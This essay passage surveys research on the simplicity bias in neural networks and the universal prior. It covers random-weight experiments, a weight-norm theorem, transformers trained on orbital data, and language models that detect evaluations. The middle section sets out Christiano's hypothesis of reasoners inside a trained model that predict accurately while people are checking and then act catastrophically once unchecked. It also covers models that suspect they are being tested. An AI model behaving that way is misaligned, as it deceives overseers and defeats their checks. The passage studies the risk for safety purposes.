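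Experiments do show a bias towards simplicity. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; later version 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied small networks that give a yes or no answer to each of 128 inputs, so there are 2^128 possible lists of answers. They set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting lists. They measured each list's complexity by how well a compression method could shorten it. More complex lists were less probable, and the upper limit on a list's probability fell exponentially as its complexity increased.

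They then weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution, trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs, and tested them on the other 64. The network with the stronger bias made clearly fewer mistakes when the right answers followed a simple pattern, but both did badly when the pattern was very complex. A learner that chose at random among all the lists that fitted the training data did no better than chance.

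This bias is closer to simplicity over observations than to simplicity over laws, because it applies to the list of answers, not to a world that might have produced the questions. It also depends on the design, as the wider starting weights show. Sterkenburg sees little use or even meaning in treating such a bias as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior, since every real predictor corresponds to some computable measure of description length. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory proves that a simple class of models generalises well, but the newer explanations, which appeal to the simplicity of individual models, have no such proof.

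Ebtekar and colleagues are more optimistic. They think there is evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. They also propose measuring description length relative to the information a system already has. For example, "Text of *Hamlet*" is a complete description of the play for somebody who has memorised it.

An AI that had read physics textbooks could describe our physical laws in far fewer than 16,000 bits. That alone wouldn't change the manipulators' lead, because their program and the honest one both have to single out our universe, so both would get shorter by the same amount. If the AI also had the camera's manual and the station's address, the honest bridge rule would get shorter too, which would reduce the manipulators' lead.

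Most training includes weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that as functions get more complex, the smallest total size of the weights that can compute a function approaches a constant times K/log₂ K, where K is the function's description length. The proof covers looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, and assumes that each weight has a fixed number of digits. The logarithm appears because the position of each non-zero weight also carries information. A function with a description length of about a million bits would need roughly 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size.

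The theorem describes the best possible network, which training may never find. Musat also reports that random weights do not appear to reproduce the universal prior. Among very large looped networks with independently chosen weights, either almost none have small weights or almost none ever produce output.

For safety, the theorem's most interesting feature is that it puts no limit on the number of loops. A short program that simulates a universe would therefore need few weights, so weight decay would not discourage it. In a real system, the limit on computing time has to exclude such programs.

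### Reasoners inside a trained model

In a 2020 blog post, Christiano argued that training could produce a similar problem even if no universe is simulated. A hypothesis in a broad prior can describe the world directly, or it can describe a reasoner with a better prior who then works out what the world is like. Even a reasoner who knows nothing about our world can do better than choosing programs at random, for example by considering only hypotheses that explain why the reasoner exists. If describing the reasoner takes few bits compared with the number its better prior saves, the search for good predictions will tend to find the reasoner.

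In a neural network, the reasoner would be a part of the network that pursues goals and predicts well because doing so serves them. Christiano worries that such a system might be very good at questions that are easy to check, such as what the next frame will show, and much worse at harder questions, such as whether the reactor is safe. AIs that never need to answer the harder questions would then have an advantage over AIs built to help people. He also worries that many different goals give a reason to predict well while people are checking. A model with one of those goals could be accurate throughout training and do something catastrophic once nobody could check its predictions.

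A penalty on running time does not protect against this, because the reasoner only has to fit inside the network. Steiner nevertheless warns against treating the two problems as one. The universal prior contains manipulators because it has enough computing power to run whole worlds until life evolves, whereas a network would contain agents because agents are good at solving problems. Evidence about one problem is therefore of little use in judging the other, and the case against simulated universes does not address Christiano's worry.

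Christiano's preferred remedy is to give the AI a prior so good that no reasoner inside it could do better. He considers it unclear how serious the problem is in practice. This is hard to test because nobody can write down the right prior for comparison.

The cautious design in which an AI declines to predict when its hypotheses disagree would also be hard to apply, since training usually produces one network rather than a collection of rival hypotheses. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different starting points, or training a second network to make the opposite prediction and comparing how long training took or how large the weights became.

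### Predicting orbits without gravity

If trained networks preferred short laws, we would expect a network trained only on data generated by Newton's law of gravity to find that law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by simulating ten million solar systems and recording the positions of each planet and its sun at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

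The researchers then gave the network a little more training to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces and had it predict the rest. A network that already used Newton's law should need very little extra training to do this, but this network's predictions were poor.

The researchers also trained it on force strengths from thousands of other systems and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula in each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers ran it on a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities.

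They also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) ten of the 450 force values for each of five solar systems, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were again poor, but this test was much smaller, and newer models have since replaced all three.

Two replies appeared in February 2026. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the network's design. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from data which bins were next to each other, and it never learned this very well. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, added noise during training so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors, and varied how many past positions it could use. They then checked which quantities a linear formula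 could recover from its internal activity.

| Past positions visible | R² for the gravitational force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given two positions, the network used Newton's approach, calculating a force and using it to predict the planet's motion. When it had a hundred, it fitted an ellipse to all of them and continued the curve, as Kepler would have. The Keplerian network also forecast more accurately because noise affected it less. Training an AI only on its prediction errors would therefore not favor the force law, even though that law also applies to problems other than orbits.

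Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the additional training used in the test damaged the knowledge it was supposed to reveal, partly because the star in the new data always had the same mass. They left the original network unchanged and fitted a linear formula to its internal activity. The resulting forces had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones on 50 new test sets, compared with 0.05 after the additional training. The formula they recovered from the unchanged network contained an inverse-square term and other terms that do not belong in Newton's law.

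This is good evidence that the network contained information about gravity, but not that it used that information to make predictions. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that a network may contain several such quantities, and that this kind of test can't tell which ones the network relies on.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. Training a network to report angular momentum as well as positions improved its forecasts of orbits, but they conclude that better readouts of physical quantities do not necessarily make long forecasts more reliable.

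These networks therefore do not implement simplicity over laws, although their designers can push them towards it. They also predicted almost perfectly using shortcuts far smaller than a simulated universe, which supports Steiner's view of what real systems contain. However, a model that relies on a shortcut, such as the usual behaviour of a gauge, may fail when the reactor does something new, even if nobody is manipulating it.

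### Models that suspect a test

Language models sometimes conclude that their situation is not what it appears to be. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for humans. In the same year, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked, without being asked, that it might be in a test.

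A model's suspicion that it is being tested resembles the third hypothesis about the camera, in which somebody supplies the inputs and there is no power station. But this suspicion can arise without an unusual prior, from ordinary clues such as an exam-like format or an implausibly convenient temptation. Suppose that 10% of a model's conversations are tests and that some odd detail is 20 times as common in tests as in real use. By Bayes' theorem, a conversation with that detail has a 69% probability of being a test. The suspicion may well be correct, because developers test their models often.

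A malign prior would produce a different pattern. The AI would believe in simulators because their program was shorter, so its belief would remain after the designers had removed every clue and would be much stronger than the actual frequency of tests could justify. Neither measurement tested for either sign, so a high rate of suspicion in those results is not evidence of a malign prior.
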